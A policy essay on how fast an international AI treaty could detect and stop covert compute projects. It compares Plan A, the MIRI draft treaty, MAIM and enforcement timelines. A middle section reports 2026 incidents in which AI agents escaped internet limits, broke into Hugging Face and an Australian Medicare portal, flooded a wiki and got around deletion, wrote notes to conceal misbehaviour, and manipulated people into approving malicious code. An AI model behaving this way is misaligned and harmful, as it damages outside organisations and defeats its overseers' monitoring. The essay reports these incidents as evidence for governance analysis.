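The estimate is also a number of chips, not a number of months the project would stay hidden. The team thinks other parties would very likely detect a project with 500,000 H100-equivalents eventually, but it is less sure of this than of its forecast for 2040. It expects that by then, reliable lie detectors and methods of checking AI work without exposing secrets will have ruled out a covert project. Neither technology exists in the form the scenario needs. Team members had different intuitions about covert projects while writing the scenario, and they still consider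 the estimate very uncertain.

Plan A tolerates some cheating because it aims to make cheating not worthwhile. It would let lawful computing power keep growing while holding back new algorithms, because a covert project can copy algorithms but not chips. About half of the 200 million H100-equivalents would go to AI research, 200 times as many as a covert project with 500,000 would have. The covert project would progress slowly and remain behind.

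The same hidden project would be much more dangerous under a treaty that stopped all frontier training, because nobody would be ahead of it. But letting lawful compute grow would shorten every party's breakout time if the agreement collapsed.

### The assumption that divides optimists from sceptics

Researchers who are hopeful about verification rely on several methods. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a 2025 report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes looking for hidden sites with satellites, aircraft, power data, whistleblowers and human intelligence. Another plan from the same year proposes six largely independent layers of verification.

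Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, doubts that any such system can work without trust. The parties would have to trust one another's initial declarations of compute, as well as the inspectors and the monitoring equipment. He also notes that Plan A aims to cover about 99% of the world's AI compute within roughly three years, although the plan acknowledges that many of the systems it needs do not yet exist. IFP recommends that US intelligence agencies develop their own means of monitoring AI compute, which suggests that their current ones are inadequate.

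Better equipment and more inspectors could address part of this criticism. The deeper disagreement is over whether dangerous AI will continue to need many chips. If it does, a violator has to buy, house and power them, and the other parties could notice at any stage. If a few hundred chips become enough, a violator can skip most of the build-up, and all the layers of verification designed to find large sites fail together.

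In the online discussion of AI Futures Project's scenario, one reader argued that researchers would probably discover an algorithm that could make AI superhuman on modest hardware. Another thought this unlikely, arguing that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on a lot of compute. A reply in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* also defends the team's model, because sudden improvements that need far less compute than frontier AI uses have been rare.

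History supports the reply on sudden jumps, but gradual progress could have the same effect. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three a year, as Epoch AI estimates, a project that needs 100,000 chips today will need 10,000 in about two years, which would put it at the edge of what satellites can recognise. Across Epoch AI's range of estimates, this tenfold drop would take between 1.3 and 3.3 years. If an agreement slowed progress to a factor of 1.5 a year, it would take almost six years.

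People also disagree about how far an agreement could slow progress on algorithms. Plan A would limit research on new algorithms but keep that research public. The reader who feared a breakthrough wanted to restrict publication as well, and to place Chinese officials and researchers in American laboratories and Americans in Chinese ones. Another participant objected that both governments would then learn of any very efficient algorithm, and that each could run it in secret.

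## Observation: how quickly the AI incidents of 2026 were noticed and answered

During 2026, AI developers repeatedly found that their models had broken into other organisations' computers or got around limits on internet access. These were accidents in the companies' own tests and training, and no treaty prohibited them. However, they provide the only record of when unauthorised AI activity began, was noticed and was stopped.

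The companies could read their own systems' logs, and as the operators they wanted the activity to stop. Accusers in a compliance dispute would have neither advantage. But the companies weren't looking for misconduct as hard as an intelligence agency might look for a covert project. The delays therefore don't set a strict minimum for a treaty, although they occurred without any state's obstruction.

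The numbers in brackets are days since the activity began, unless marked otherwise.

| Incident | Began | Noticed | Disclosed | Stopped or contained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 11 July | By 13 July (2), by Hugging Face | 16 July (5); OpenAI's role 21 July (10) | Access cut 13 July (2); test runs stopped from 19 July (8) |
| OpenAI agents fill a German wiki | By June | June, by moderators | 4 September, by outside researchers | Unknown |
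| OpenAI agent enters an Australian Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August (54), by OpenAI | To the government, 10 September (83) | Portal offline 15 September (88) |
| OpenAI model uses an exposed access key | 15 May | 25 May (10), by OpenAI | 16 September (124) | Unknown |
| OpenAI model adds stray instructions to its notes | 18 July | 9 August (22), by OpenAI | 16 September (60) | Unknown |
| Anthropic models breach three organisations | From April | Unknown | 30 July (3–4 months) | Unknown |
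| Google's Gemini test | May | Unknown | September (3–5 months) | Unknown |
| OpenAI model gets around offline training | 20 September | Same day, by OpenAI | By late September | Within about 3 hours |

### Six weeks of warnings before the Hugging Face attack

The attack on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, began during a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can exploit software vulnerabilities. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI explains that the AI agents being tested had no direct internet access but could fetch software from an internal package store. The agents found a flaw in the store that let them reach the internet, guessed that Hugging Face might host solutions to their tasks, and found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally published. On 11 July they began extracting secrets from Hugging Face's production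 servers, and within hours were running their own commands on those servers.

Hugging Face noticed its incident quickly. The blogger Dubach, citing the company's timeline, writes that it cut off access on 13 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published three days later, credits the detection to software that uses language models to sort security alerts. The company also used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours instead of days. It first tried commercial frontier models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack code, so it switched to the open-weight model GLM-5.2.

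Hugging Face knew that AI agents had attacked it, but not which model they used, and it reported the case to law enforcement. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer worried about its own data. Two days later, an alert inside OpenAI led its staff to files the agents had stored elsewhere, which contained Hugging Face credentials. The companies compared their findings on 20 July. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the same credentials, and the name of an OpenAI server appeared in its investigation. Hugging Face might eventually have traced the attack to OpenAI on its own. OpenAI's cooperation settled the question within a day, whereas Russia denied for more than four years that its missile existed.

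OpenAI had seen signs of trouble long before the alert of 19 July:

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board in the package store, and saw cases of forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and the message board, but the on-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the test.
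- On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded the store, responders found that they had gained administrator control. OpenAI rebuilt the store and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. Just after midnight on 8 July (UTC), agents were back on the internet.

The length of the delays therefore depends on what counts as credible evidence, as it did with the Soviet biological weapons programme. If the count starts on 26 May, OpenAI had evidence of unauthorised internet access almost as soon as it happened, but took 54 days to begin stopping the runs. If it starts with the alert of 19 July, detection came eight days after the attack on Hugging Face began, and the response took five and a half hours.

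Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, "with the benefit of hindsight". It adds that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp how significant the message board was. Hindsight does make the warnings look clearer, and without knowing how many similar alerts turned out to be harmless, an outsider can't tell how unreasonable it was to let the test continue on 27 June. Resuming the tests on 7 July is harder to defend, because by then OpenAI knew that agents had taken over part of its infrastructure.

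### The wiki, and why outsiders noticed

Outsiders were entirely responsible for uncovering the German case. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found about 17,000 posts by AI agents on a software developers' wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Fortune (2026) reports that moderators began deleting the pages in June and that one agent responded by posting a workaround for the others.

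The activity stopped abruptly after people or organisations linked to OpenAI visited the wiki. The researchers infer that OpenAI employees discovered the agents and shut them down. If so, the company knew about the incident for some time before the researchers published their report on 4 September. The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the incident.

Hugging Face and the wiki's moderators noticed the agents because the agents were using their computers. A covert training project would run on the violator's own chips, so outsiders would have to look for it unless its models escaped or attacked someone.

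### What OpenAI found in its own records

OpenAI had asked an agent to research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from nearly 100 pages of emails and messages released in parliament. In Australian time, the 88 days from the breach to the portal's closure divide as follows:

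| Stage | Dates | Days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI has not noticed | 19 June – 12 August | Up to 54 |
| OpenAI knows but has not told Australia | 12 August – 10 September | At least 29 |
| Australia checks the report and acts | 10–15 September | 5 |

(Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts from the American date of the breach, 18 June.)

OpenAI found the breach in a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It already had the relevant records but took almost two months to find them. An AI treaty that relied on logs from declared data centres could have the same problem, because inspectors would be looking for a few forbidden jobs among an enormous number of lawful ones.

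OpenAI said it spent the next 29 days "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. It could have sent a preliminary warning while it checked, though some checking was reasonable because a false report would have wasted the agency's time. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about both the delay and the way OpenAI reported the news, which was by emailing a public mailbox for security tips. Nobody at Services Australia read the message for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office heard about it only on 19 September.

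Even with the planned US-Chinese incident channel, a government could not pass on a warning about something that its own companies had not noticed.

OpenAI disclosed six smaller incidents on 16 September. Discovery took ten days for the exposed access key and 22 days for the stray instructions, according to Mediafax's Romanian report *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI care au ridicat riscuri*. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* describes another incident, in which a model uploaded a file to the internet in October 2025 so that it could cite the file as a source. This seems to be the case that, according to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*, OpenAI discovered on 25 May 2026. If so, OpenAI took about seven months to detect the incident and almost four more to disclose it.

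Other developers were also slow to disclose incidents. Anthropic took three to four months to announce that its models had breached three organisations during tests. According to the Chinese report *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 被欧盟调查，若认定违反 AI 法案最高罚全球 3% 营业额* (IT之家), Anthropic's Mythos model invented online identities, tried to manipulate people into approving malicious code, and uploaded a harmful software package. Google took three to five months to confirm the incident in its Gemini test. According to The Indian Express, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI also reported incidents months late.

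OpenAI responded much faster to the incident of 20 September, when a model got around its offline restriction, and stopped the run within about three hours. Better monitoring may explain the speed. By late August the company had deployed software that monitors the models' written reasoning, and it claims this software would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. But one quick response is weak evidence that detection has improved in general.

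Some of the agents hid the activity from the companies. Mediafax reports that during the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's monitoring found that 2.15% of the summaries it checked contained notes in which the model told itself to conceal mistakes or other misbehaviour. The figure for the later GPT-6 Astra was 0.27%. If models become better at concealment, even an honest developer could find misbehaviour harder to detect.

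### Stopping the runs, then finding every copy

OpenAI began shutting down the ExploitGym runs on 19 July, five and a half hours after the alert. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, took control of a host machine and created an administrator account. One agent solved its assigned task three minutes before the shutdown began.

OpenAI took longer to shut down the model itself. By 23 July staff reported that they had stopped everything that used the family of research models behind the attack and had locked down the weights. On 25 July the company stopped all training and inference for the main model and its derivatives. It then found another checkpoint from the same family still in use, and shut that down on 29 July. OpenAI had full access to its own computers, yet it overlooked a running copy for six days after the reported shutdown. Outside inspectors would find it much harder to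 confirm that a government had deleted a model.

OpenAI announced its two-week training pause on 18 August, 29 days after linking its agents to the attack. According to thezvi, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", so the pause responded to more than the July incident.

These dates show how fast a developer can stop its own models once it decides to. This corresponds to the time to respond, the last term in the timing condition. A state that intended to cheat would not stop because of an alert, so the other parties would have to impose a measure on computers they did not control.

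### Reporting deadlines

Several laws and voluntary rules set deadlines for reporting AI incidents, but not all of them applied in the summer of 2026.

| Rule | Deadline for reporting | In force in summer 2026? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Yes, since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has occurred | No, takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
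| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | "Without undue delay" | Yes, but the EU could enforce it only from 2 August 2026 |
| EU code of practice for these models (voluntary) | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | Yes, for companies that signed it |
| OpenAI's own framework | 6 or 12 business days; no fixed limit for complex cases | No, introduced on 16 September |

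OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack one day after discovering it, which would have met any of these deadlines. In the Medicare case, at least 29 days passed between discovery and the email to Australia. That is almost twice California's limit and nearly six times the EU code's limit for a serious cybersecurity breach.

OpenAI may not have broken either rule. Developers send these reports to officials in California or Brussels, not to the victim, so OpenAI could have met a deadline without telling Australia. The Medicare breach may also have been too minor to require a report, since SB 53 mostly covers incidents that cause death or injury or involve a catastrophic risk. Hennis (2026) argues in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that the law may not have required even a report OpenAI did file with the EU.

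OpenAI's publication rules are loosest for the incidents that matter most to outsiders. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* gives the two short deadlines for publication and reports that complex investigations have none. OpenAI said the Hugging Face attack would have been a complex investigation, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). Incidents that affect another organisation fall into this category, although Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI intends to publish an initial notice as soon as possible.

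All the legal deadlines depend on the developer knowing that something has happened. If a 72-hour rule had required OpenAI to notify Australia directly, the government would have heard by 15 August, 57 days after the breach instead of 83. The rule would not have shortened the time it took to detect the breach.

### The EU's first enforcement steps

The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act, gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and first used them later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests for information to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August.

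One set of requests concerned safety, security and outside testing. The other, sent to more than 30 companies, concerned copyright and training data. A request for information is an early step. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can do its own evaluation of a model, and the Commission can fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The Commission later confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. On 6 November it sent both companies more specific questions about how many incidents had occurred and which had affected Europe (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). This was 108 days after OpenAI publicly admitted its role in the Hugging Face attack and 96 days after the EU gained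 its powers, both longer than a 90-day training run.

Press reports in October called the requests an investigation, but in November Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, described opening investigations as something the Commission could still do. The Commission appears not to have found a violation or imposed a fine by early December. The law may be one obstacle, because lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers these incidents (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). For example, the main model in the Hugging Face attack was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, while the Act applies mainly to models on the EU market.

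The Commission could reasonably move slowly here, because Hugging Face had ended the attack by cutting off access almost three weeks before the EU's powers began, and the Commission was only gathering facts about past incidents. Virkkunen told ECO that the companies had filed incident reports, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. An AI treaty that relied on national reports would also leave its members with incomplete information, and a government running a covert project would have a strong reason to leave the project out of its reports.

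## Proposals: AI agreements designed to respond faster

Four months after the attack on Hugging Face, the European Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic for basic facts. People who design AI agreements have tried to address such delays in two ways, one for each side of the timing condition. Some provisions speed up the response, for example by setting deadlines before a dispute begins. Others make a violation take longer, so that a slower response still arrives in time.

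The most complete text is the draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would govern the treaty, and a technical body would run the inspections.

### Shortening the response

A party that suspects a violation would notify the accused, which would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to answer it. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days for an answer, and Scher and colleagues think even five may be too long. If the answer didn't settle the matter, the accuser could ask for a challenge inspection. Once the Council called for one, the accused would have 24 hours to open the site. In the meantime, officials from another party could search people and vehicles leaving the site, whereas chemical weapons inspectors may not search people or private cars. These searches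 would find data carried out on a portable drive, but not data sent over a network.

The draft sets no deadline for the Council's decision, and both of the Council's members have to agree. In a dispute between the United States and China, the accused could therefore block the inspection. An earlier draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has a council of 15 that approves inspections by majority. Scher and colleagues argue that a smaller council reflects who leads in AI and can change the rules faster, though with two members this is only possible when both agree.

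Another way to save time is to put the burden of proof on the accused. If inspectors can't establish that chips are complying, the MIRI draft requires the operator to switch them off, and inspectors then check that they stay off. An operator that had erased its records would therefore have to stop. The earlier draft goes further by presuming that anyone who trains a model beyond the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, so the accusers don't have to prove intent.

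The cost falls on innocent operators with broken equipment or incomplete records. A data centre with 100,000 chips, which cost about $3.1 billion in total, loses about $65 million for each month it sits idle if the chips last four years.

A deadline only speeds up enforcement if something happens when it passes. In the earlier draft, a developer reports a medium-sized training run in advance, and the run is approved if the agency doesn't respond within 30 days, though the agency can extend that period. This default favours the developer. Neither draft contains the opposite default, a penalty that takes effect unless someone stops it. The MIRI draft lists penalties in advance, including extra monitoring, the surrender of chips and a call for sanctions, but the Council still has to find a violation and choose a penalty.

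Continuous monitoring can speed up the detection of violations as well as their confirmation. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, interviewed in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), points out that a developer audited once a month has a month to break the rules after each visit. The auditors may also mistake a dangerous experiment for harmless safety research. Under his team's Plan A, logs from research data centres would therefore be published as the work happens, so that rival companies and governments could look for problems too. Data centres that serve customers would stay private.

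According to the interview's summary, the initial monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion, and monitoring would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. Losing their research secrets would probably cost the companies much more.

### Sabotage instead of a verdict

The quickest response would bypass the treaty procedure. In 2025 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, described a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If one state makes an aggressive bid for dominance in AI, its rivals sabotage the project. They might secretly corrupt a training run or, at the extreme, attack the data centre. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang consider such sabotage relatively easy and think the AI superpowers already face the threat of it.

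A government that acts alone doesn't have to convince allies, reveal its sources or win a vote. If it needed two weeks to decide and two weeks to carry out the sabotage, the total in the earlier ten-month example would fall to three months. That is about the length of a 90-day training run, so the government would also need to detect the project sooner.

But the government would have nobody to correct its mistakes. In the earlier example where 1% of suspicious sites were violating, a government that sabotaged every site it suspected after one month would hit 11 compliant sites for every violating one.

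*To MAIM or Not to MAIM*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, calls MAIM unrealistic and argues that the AI race gives states a stronger incentive to strike a competitor's AI infrastructure first. It proposes making systems harder to disable, as cybersecurity does. This would reduce the temptation to strike but also protect a state that violates an agreement. A state that expected sabotage might also hide its data centres, which would delay the detection of violations.

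The MIRI draft tries to regulate the same threat. It lets a party with "credible evidence" that someone is trying to build superintelligence take "Protective Actions", including cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes, without a prior vote. Except in emergencies, the party should try measures such as sanctions first. It has to state publicly what it is attacking, why, and what would make it stop, and the other parties promise not to retaliate against a measured action.

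The Council reviews the action afterwards, but it decides unanimously, so the United States or China could apparently veto a finding against itself. The promise not to retaliate would also be hard to keep, because a government whose data centre had just exploded would probably dispute that the attack was measured.

### Lengthening the violation

The earlier draft gives countries 120 days to move clusters above the limit of 16 H100-equivalents into declared facilities, and suggests that inspectors should be able to reach each facility from an international airport within 12 hours. A violator would then have to remove chips from a monitored building, or have hidden them beforehand, and connect them elsewhere. Owners of small clusters would keep their chips but might have to use them remotely.

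Scher and colleagues think governments could locate the largest data centres within days or weeks, but that moving the chips could take longer because some facilities would need more space. They suggest that countries could declare sites with more than 100,000 chips in the first ten days and those with more than 10,000 in the following 30. This would give owners of smaller sites more time to hide their chips.

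The technical body could also restrict data exchange between groups of chips. In a large training run, these groups process different data and regularly combine their corrections to the weights. With a trillion weights and two bytes per correction, each exchange involves two terabytes. The earlier draft treats servers as one cluster if they can exchange more than 25 gigabits per second. If a treaty capped each group's outside connection at that speed, one exchange would take about 11 minutes, and the 100,000 exchanges in a run would take two years. Generating text needs far less bandwidth, since a group of 128 chips producing 100 tokens per second each would send out only about 50 kilobytes per second.

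The MIRI draft would also allow limits on how fast the chips calculate and how fast they read memory. When a chip generates text, it often spends more time reading the model's weights from memory than calculating, so a limit on calculation speed would slow training more than ordinary use. A limit on memory speed would slow ordinary use too.

Developers can reduce the effect of these limits by compressing the corrections or exchanging them less often, which is one reason the draft restricts research on distributed training. Reinforcement learning consists largely of generating text, so a limit that permits text generation may slow it less. A state that expels the inspectors can also undo the limits by reconnecting its chips. If reconnecting 1.5 million chips took two months, the ten-day breakout run calculated earlier would take 70 days in total.

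The treaty's withdrawal rules would also give the other parties more time to act. A party would have to give 12 months' notice, twice as long as under the INF Treaty, and give up or disable its large chip clusters before it left. North Korea, by contrast, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty with its reactor intact. A state determined to break out might ignore the notice period too, but the others could then respond to a clear violation.

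### Computing power within a rival's reach

Plan A would make a violation take longer to succeed by keeping a covert project short of chips. According to *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, a covert project would have about one-thirtieth of the compute that the leading laboratories had before the deal. *Introducing Plan A* reports the team's estimate that such a project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

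Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* uses the plan's figures to estimate how dangerous the growing stock of lawful chips would be if the agreement collapsed. Compute grows about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. If each tenfold increase makes an uncontrolled burst of AI self-improvement five times as fast, the burst would be 25 times as fast in 2033 as in 2030, and about 600 times as fast in 2040. A process that would have taken a year in 2030 would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

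Plan A's answer is "mutually assured compute destruction", which would let each country disable the other's new computing power. The team proposes two methods:

- **Codes.** New American chips would stop working unless China kept sending them a code, and new Chinese chips would need one from the United States.
- **Location.** The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, and China would build its own in Canada. If the deal collapsed, each country could seize the other's sites, and Kokotajlo expects the staff to destroy the chips first.

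The codes would cause the least bloodshed, but someone might hack them. The second method is harder to fool, and Kokotajlo thinks it is less likely to start a war than firing missiles at data centres outside Washington. Older data centres could stay where they are, because the aim is to return both countries to the computing power they had before the deal.

Friedman objects that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient sites when they are sovereign countries with their own interests. Kokotajlo replies that other countries could take their place, and that hosts could receive money, part-ownership or a say in how AI develops. The plan would also be more complicated if more countries had advanced AI. Forethought points out that if Europe caught up and put some of its data centres within China's reach, the United States would have to rely on China to disable them.

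Forethought's main doubt is whether a government would actually destroy the other country's data centres in response to a violation. Fear of retaliation stops countries from launching nuclear attacks, but here it could stop a country from punishing a violation, because the country would lose its own data centres in return. China would have a further reason to hold back, because the exchange would leave it further behind the United States. Each country would keep some chips in storage, out of the other's reach, and most of these would be American. By Forethought's reading of the plan, destruction would cut China's compute from about half of the American total to a tenth.

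Kokotajlo thinks the cost of destroying data centres should be enormous, so that no government does it over a tariff. A government would do it only to prevent something worse, and would handle lesser worries through ordinary diplomacy. He accepts that a country might proceed to superintelligence because it correctly expects the others not to act. He thinks even that would be better than an unregulated race, because everyone would have had several more years to prepare.

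Forethought would start with the opposite restriction, banning new data centres and chip factories while letting algorithms improve slowly. If the deal then collapsed, anyone who wanted to race ahead would need time to build more computing power. Kokotajlo is sympathetic, but notes that nobody can uninvent an algorithm. He also thinks new methods are more likely than larger data centres to make existing safety techniques fail, and that safe methods may need the extra computing power.

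### One covert project under three designs

Suppose a state starts a covert project with 1.5 million H100-equivalents on 1 January 2030. It collects chips, builds its sites and runs experiments for two years. The final training run starts on 1 January 2032 and ends on 31 March, after 90 days and about 5 × 10^27 FLOP. The end of training is the deadline. All of these dates are assumptions, as are most of the response times:

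- **INF-style consultation** takes five years from detection to withdrawal, as the INF dispute did from the public charge. This is generous, since it assumes that the accuser goes public at once and that withdrawal stops the project.
- **Inspection with an automatic penalty** is a hypothetical design. The accused gets five days to explain and must then open the site within 24 hours. If it hasn't shown that it is complying by day 30, sanctions start without a vote, and they force it to stop 60 days later.
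- **Continuous monitoring with pre-authorised shutdown** takes two days, one to check the evidence and one to disable the chips.

The table shows when each design would stop the project.

| Detection | Consultation | Automatic penalty | Pre-authorised shutdown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 January 2031 | January 2036, 45 months late | 1 April 2031, in time | 3 January 2031, in time |
| 1 October 2031 | October 2036, 54 months late | 30 December 2031, in time | 3 October 2031, in time |
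| 15 January 2032 | January 2037, almost 5 years late | 14 April 2032, 14 days late | 17 January 2032, in time |
| 30 March 2032 | March 2037, 5 years late | 28 June 2032, 89 days late | 1 April 2032, 1 day late |

The automatic penalty can meet the deadline only if detection occurs by 1 January 2032, the day training starts, and the shutdown only if it occurs by 29 March. Consultation would have had to begin in March 2027, almost three years before the project began.

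The weakest assumption about the penalty is that sanctions would take 60 days to work. Iran and North Korea continued their nuclear programmes under sanctions. If the sanctions took a year to work, the other parties would have to detect the project by early March 2031, ten months before training began.

The shutdown works only on chips the other parties can reach. A hidden chip that needed a rival's code would never have worked, so the project would probably use older chips or ones whose locks it had disabled. The other parties could then switch off only the violator's lawful chips. They would need sabotage or force to stop the project, with the risks already described.

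The fastest design also gains less than the table suggests. If the others have a 5% chance of finding the project each month, they find it early enough for the automatic penalty in 71% of cases and for the shutdown in 75%. A response that took eight months, as long as the INF Treaty's ultimatum and notice period together, would still be in time in 62% of cases. When a violation takes more than two years to complete, cutting the response from years to months matters much more than cutting it from months to days.

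If the state instead used a declared data centre and needed only the 90 days of training, the automatic penalty would succeed only if detection were immediate. The two-day shutdown would then be far more valuable, and more likely to work because the chips would be in a known place.

The deadline could also be much later. If the AI Futures Project is right that a covert project would need over a decade to gain a decisive advantage, the point of no return would fall after January 2040, and even consultation would be fast enough in every row. That estimate depends on Plan A also slowing the spread of better algorithms, and the later deadline wouldn't apply to a treaty meant to prevent the forbidden run itself.

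### Mistakes, vetoes and political will

An automatic penalty would sometimes punish an innocent party, such as one that couldn't clear itself within 30 days without exposing a military secret. Drafters could limit the damage by making the first penalty reversible. A month's pause at an innocent 100,000-chip site would waste about $65 million, while destroying the chips would cost almost 50 times as much, not counting any deaths. Inspectors would have to stay at the site during the pause to keep a violator from exploiting it.

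Great powers may refuse such rules. The MIRI draft accommodates the United States and China by requiring unanimity and by allowing more automated monitoring and less physical access at sensitive sites. These concessions make the agreement easier to sign but slower or weaker in a dispute between the two. Plan A would require more of both countries. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that each leader would have to put their country's economy at the mercy of its greatest rival, and that the plan explains in detail how the two sides could watch and disable each other's compute but not how they would make decisions together. One of the plan's creators replied that transparency and the threat of destruction would improve on the present even if countries handled everything else case by case.

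Plan A's creators put the chance of it or something like it at 5% to 20%. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) concedes that governments lack the will for its treaty, but argues that a crisis or public pressure could change this suddenly. It suggests building up in stages, starting with a joint promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure. The second stage includes secure channels between senior AI officials, but Washington and Beijing do not appear to have opened even their incident channel yet.

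Even if a treaty has fast procedures, governments might not use them. The Europeans could have triggered the Iranian snapback years before they did. Forethought suggests removing this hesitation by letting highly reliable AI systems bomb data centres without human approval when they detect a violation. That would make the threat more credible, but nobody could stop an attack based on a false alarm. Governments that hesitate to punish a violation would also have to give up the decision before they knew how it would affect them.
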